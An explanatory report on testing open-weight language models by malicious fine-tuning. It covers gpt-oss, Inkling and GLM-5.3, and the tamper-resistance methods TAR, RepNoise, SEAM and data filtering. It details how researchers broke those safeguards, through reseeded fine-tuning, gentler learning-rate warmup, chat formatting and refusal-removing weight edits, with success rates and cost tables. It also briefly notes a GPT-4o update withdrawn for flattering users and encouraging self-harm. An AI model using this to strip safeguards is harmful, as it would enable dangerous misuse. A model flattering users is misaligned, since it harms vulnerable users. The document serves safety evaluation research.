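OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also concluded that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models. According to Wallace and colleagues, these results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

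The second conclusion depended partly on timing. SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open-weight model at the time. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found in a follow-up comparison that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If those two models had come out a month or two later, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step on the same test results.

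OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered highly urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on finding errors in procedures, created a new test that the model couldn't have seen online, and tried better software for running the model on cybersecurity tasks.

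OpenAI explains why it turned down the other three urgent requests:

- **Choosing the best of several attempts throughout the tests.** OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High.** The reviewers' concern was that it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI thought that removing it would leave a major gap.
- **Combining open and closed models.** The proposal was to use a closed model's answer wherever it didn't refuse, to see how much an open-weight model could add. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions anyway.

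The dispute over ProtocolQA matters because the fine-tuned model scored below experts on it. Dropping the test would have removed one reason for judging the model below High, although the TroubleshootingBench result would have remained.

### Added risk, compared with what?

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. If C(m) is the highest score that anyone could get from model m by changing its weights, then the marginal gain from a new model n is

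C(n) − max C(m), for all open-weight models m already published

OpenAI estimated the first term by training gpt-oss as hard as it could. For the second, it jailbroke the other models when they refused but didn't fine-tune them. They might have scored higher after the same training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which is a cautious error. But if OpenAI failed to find the best way to train gpt-oss, C(n) was too low, and the two errors may not cancel out.

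A bigger problem with a marginal test is that small increases add up when many developers use it. If each of ten releases scores three points above the best model before it, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise the best score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the total risk.

Unlike an absolute limit such as High, the comparison level rises as better models become available, and it has already risen a long way. gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (July 2026) reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 40.1% on the exam's text questions. The exam doesn't test dangerous skills, but the gap suggests that a developer could now publish a model much more capable than gpt-oss and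 truthfully report that it adds little to what is available.

### How long the estimate lasts

OpenAI's training team was a strong stand-in for an attacker because it used the company's best reinforcement learning methods and knew the model better than any outsider. Few criminals could have done as well in 2025, so the result was a more convincing upper estimate of how dangerous the model could be made than one from an outside team with a standard fine-tuning program.

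The result still only shows how dangerous that team could make the model with the methods it had that summer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were basic and that they didn't restore the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed from the original training data. They found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without the same reduction in biology data. This suggests that adding the data back might not help much, but they didn't try it.

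The cybersecurity estimate seems particularly likely to become outdated. The model's main weaknesses were in planning and using tools, and developers have since worked hard on both. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, is an example of what later training can do. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but scored 50% higher on Z.ai's own coding benchmark, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Z.ai also reported that it was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and attributed the gains to additional training. An attacker might not match a developer with many specialists, but a malicious fine-tuning test of GLM-5.2 would have needed to anticipate such gains to give a safe estimate.

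Good training infrastructure is also getting easier to obtain. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, sells access to Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune models with their own data and training methods without building the training system.

A developer can respond to new methods only if it still controls the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A developer could still repeat the test on its old weights each year. If newer methods elicited much more capability, it would know to require a wider margin below the threshold before its next release.

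### Which developers have repeated the test

Few developers had followed OpenAI's example by October 2025. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released that year, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. Only gpt-oss came with a reported tampering test. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

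Thinking Machines Lab did something similar in 2026, fine-tuning Inkling and Inkling-Small to stop refusing. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound could make harmful skills easier to use. OpenAI didn't have to consider this for gpt-oss, which handles only text.

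The company gives no scores for the versions without refusals, so outsiders can't check how close they came to any limit. It also describes training the models to comply, but not training them in biology or hacking. For gpt-oss, much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing, so this simpler test may catch a large part of the risk, though it would miss whatever specialised training adds.

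Z.ai took a different approach with GLM-5.3. It trained the model on cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments, then delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners evaluated the model during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as a reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

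| Open-weight release | Reported test with altered weights | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) | None | – |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Refusals removed, then training in biology and hacking | Below High; small gain over other open-weight models in biology |
| Nine other popular model families (2025) | None as of October 2025 | – |
| Inkling, Inkling-Small (2026) | Refusals removed | No material added risk; no scores published |
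| GLM-5.3 (2026) | None described; partners evaluated the model | Weights published after the delay |

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Its account of the GLM-5.3 release mentions the partners' evaluations but no such test. Z.ai had trained that model to find and exploit vulnerabilities, so partners who tested it without refusals could have measured much of its hacking ability directly. They would have learned less about its potential ability in biology, where an attacker might train it further in ways Z.ai hadn't.

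## Safeguards meant to survive changes to open weights

A developer can use malicious fine-tuning to learn how dangerous its open weights could become, but this doesn't make them safer. Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that an attacker would struggle to train away. With such a safeguard, a developer could publish a model without assuming that someone would remove its refusals within minutes.

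### Training against a simulated attacker

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks on its own model. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how much harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would recover less. It repeats this with many versions of the attack and also trains the model on ordinary text to keep it useful.

An early method, TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance, 2024), first scrambles the model's activations on a dangerous subject. It then adjusts the weights θ to minimise

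α · E[R(attack(θ))] + β · G(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, R measures how much the attack recovered, and E is the average over many attacks. G measures the model's errors on harmless text, and α and β set the balance between R and G. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a long attack takes too much computing, so TAR calculates which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original.

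RepNoise, also from 2024, pushes the model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise, without simulating attacks. This should leave less for fine-tuning to recover.

The RepNoise paper reported that a Llama 2 7B model with the safeguard still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper reported testing a Llama 3 8B model against 28 attacks and claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 training steps. By comparison, Che and colleagues undid most unlearning methods within 16 steps.

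### What happened when other researchers repeated the attacks

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attacked the released models again, using only fine-tuning because neither method was claimed to stop any other kind of attack.

The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the attacker's training examples. The original code had used the same order every time, so each attack had only one possible outcome. They ran each attack five times with different orders. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely, leaving the model's WMDP-Bio score near the 25% expected from guessing, and that a third raised it to about 45%. In the best of its five new runs, each of the three attacks raised the score above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's 71%. RepNoise also failed at two of the three training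 speeds tested, where the best run made the model almost as harmful as one without RepNoise.

The new runs varied widely and the published figures fell within their range, so each original test gave only one of many possible results. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best model.

Other small changes also helped the attacker:

- **Standard training software.** The original RepNoise attack wasted effort on training the model to predict padding, the filler that makes examples equally long. With that fixed and a widely used training program, the attack worked more consistently.
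- **A gentler start.** TAR caused huge gradients in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which threw the weights off course. Qi and colleagues increased the step size gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, then reduced it again, and the attack recovered most of the knowledge every time.
- **A different question format.** The first released version of TAR scored about 25% when the test looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its whole answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

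A second version of TAR fixed the formatting problem but often wrote nonsense when asked harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model. It also complied with 18.8% of one set of general harmful requests, up from 4.3%, so protecting one subject had weakened refusals elsewhere.

Neither method seems to have removed the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely undid RepNoise, and fine-tuning on text that TAR was not meant to affect largely restored the biology score.

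These results are much worse for TAR than the 36% it scored after tampering in Che and colleagues' test. Che and colleagues trained their own version of TAR, and its poor fluency may have made it harder to attack. Another possible explanation is that their attacks lacked the gentler start.

Qi and colleagues also criticise how TAR's developers reported their results. The developers had found that LoRA fine-tuning largely broke the safeguard, but only two of their 28 attacks used it, and the main table averaged the results. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two reached 70%, the average would be about 28%, which looks like success even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

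They recommend using well-tested training software, designing attacks for the particular defence, and reporting the worst result after repeating every attack with different random seeds. Developers should also check for side effects on a broad range of tasks and limit their claims to the attacks they have covered. Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, they should check that training on unrelated data doesn't bring it back.

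### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

A defence against fine-tuning may do little against someone who changes the weights in another way. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Their main attack edits the weights to remove an activation pattern associated with refusing.

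They tested TAR and SEAM. SEAM, a 2025 method, is meant to make a model's harmless answers worse as an attacker fine-tunes it to give better harmful ones. An attacker who fine-tunes for long enough should end up with a useless model.

On Llama 3.1 8B without either defence, the edit raised the attack success rate from 13% to 85% on BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, and from 5% and 7% to 97% on two others, AdvBench and HarmBench. The attacker could make 96 different versions of the edit, and a request counted as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. Kuo and colleagues also measured how well the attack worked with fewer versions, chosen either at random or by trying them on other requests first:

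| Requests and defence | No attack | 1 random edit | 20 random edits | 10 edits chosen in advance | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, SEAM | 2% | 4% | 39% | 70% | 73% |
| BeaverTails, TAR | 5% | 5% | 19% | 15% | 26% |
| AdvBench, SEAM | 0% | 4% | 49% | 96% | 96% |
| AdvBench, TAR | 4% | 13% | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| HarmBench, SEAM | 1% | 5% | 56% | 93% | 93% |
| HarmBench, TAR | 29% | 30% | 66% | 61% | 77% |

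SEAM offered almost no protection once the attacker had picked a few good edits. The TAR results are harder to interpret. The paper's main results report 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench for what it describes as the same 96-version search. On HarmBench, a single random edit also did no better than no attack, so much of the rise to 77% may come from having 96 tries. A fairer comparison would give the unedited model 96 tries too.

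Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copies of TAR to refuse harmful requests in general. TAR's developers had claimed only a marginal benefit for that use, and their main claim was about removing knowledge of weapons.

The edit did little damage to the models. Applying one version of it to every request lowered the SEAM model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.0% to 61.5%. TAR's training had done far more damage. The TAR model scored 47.4% before any attack, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. On the 8B models, prefilling a generic agreement was a much weaker attack than the edit.

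In a separate comparison on BeaverTails, with a different judge, Kuo and colleagues ran both kinds of attack. They also tried ART, their own method, which simulates the weight edit during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning:

| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% |

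ART reduced the success of the attack used in its training but gave no protection against fine-tuning. It also raised a small Gemma model's refusal rate for harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

Both attacks in the table need access to the full weights. Readers therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that a safeguard survived white-box testing unless the developer also lists what the testers did with the weights. Testers should start with the attacks that need the fewest resources, because a real attacker probably will. In this comparison, fine-tuning was the weaker attack even on the undefended model, though its training data contained only 100 harmful examples.

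### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

TAR, SEAM and RepNoise all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead remove that material from the training data, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered text.

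Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a second model to keep harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

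The evaluation measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version, so the evaluation dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also included a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 documents related to the missing subject. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers on an unfiltered model.

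Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

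O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds less. This holds for a question with a one-line answer, but a capable model could still help a novice understand and combine many documents.

The experiment used small models that the researchers hadn't trained to follow instructions. A larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the text left after filtering. Earlier studies that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

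### Kimi K3.1 Pro's reduced hacking score

Moonshot used a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

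Moonshot filtered much later in training than O'Brien and colleagues did. It removed hacking material from mid-training, a stage that uses selected text, and from reinforcement learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new Kimi model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, so it probably kept whatever that base had learned about hacking. Moonshot also kept the model's general coding skills, which are useful for hacking.

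The cut may still have served Moonshot's stated aim of not publishing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces Moonshot's results, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the filtering. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent also reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it.

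K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% as released, but an attacker can train it further. To measure how durable the reduction is, a tester would have to fine-tune the model on hacking tasks and record what it takes to bring the score back to 90.5%. News coverage of the release mentions no such test.

The model's size would raise the attacker's costs. ITHome puts the uncompressed weights at about 5.6 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 70 H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, those chips would cost about $3,400 a day, and fine-tuning all the weights would take more chips. This expense is a serious obstacle for a novice, but it isn't a result of Moonshot's filtering.

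### Stating durability as a cost to the attacker

Qi and colleagues mention the TL-15 rating for physical safes, which means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, not that it is unbreakable. A developer can describe a safeguard in the same way, by naming the attacker's tools and the resources the attacker had to use.

If c(a) is the cost of attack a and s(a) the score or success rate it reaches, the price of reaching a level τ is

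P(τ) = min{c(a) : s(a) ≥ τ}

An attack that reaches τ sets an upper limit on the effort needed to break the safeguard. A failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because another method might succeed with less effort. SEAM might seem hard to break in a test that uses only fine-tuning, even though the weight edit would break it with almost no effort.

The table puts the attacks on a common scale. The prices are rough estimates of computing costs alone, assuming $2 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of full speed and $3 an hour for the newer H200.

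| Target | Attack | Data and training | Computing | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 7B | Fine-tuning on harmless examples | 100 examples, 25 passes | 3–4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs | Under 10 cents | Largely undone |
| TAR, 8B | Fine-tuning with a gentler start | About 6,000 examples, 1,000 steps | 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | About $1 | Largely undone |
| SEAM, 8B | Weight edit | 256 prompts, no training | Not reported | – | 73% to 96% success |
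| Filtered model, 6.9B | Fine-tuning on biology documents | 24,453 documents, 10,000 steps | About 10¹⁹ FLOPs | About $100 | Resisted |

The filtered model withstood about $100 worth of training, roughly a hundred times as much as TAR did, but $100 is still very little. Ten times as much training would cost about $1,000. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who can run 100 training steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands.

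They think good training data would be the larger expense. The WMDP datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars for data and a lot of expert help. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the WMDP material, which is a fairly harmless substitute. If so, a developer should report how many steps and specialised examples an attack needed, and how hard the examples were to obtain.

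The developer should compare the price of removing the safeguards with the budget of the most capable attacker who might share the altered model, since anyone can download it for free once it is shared.
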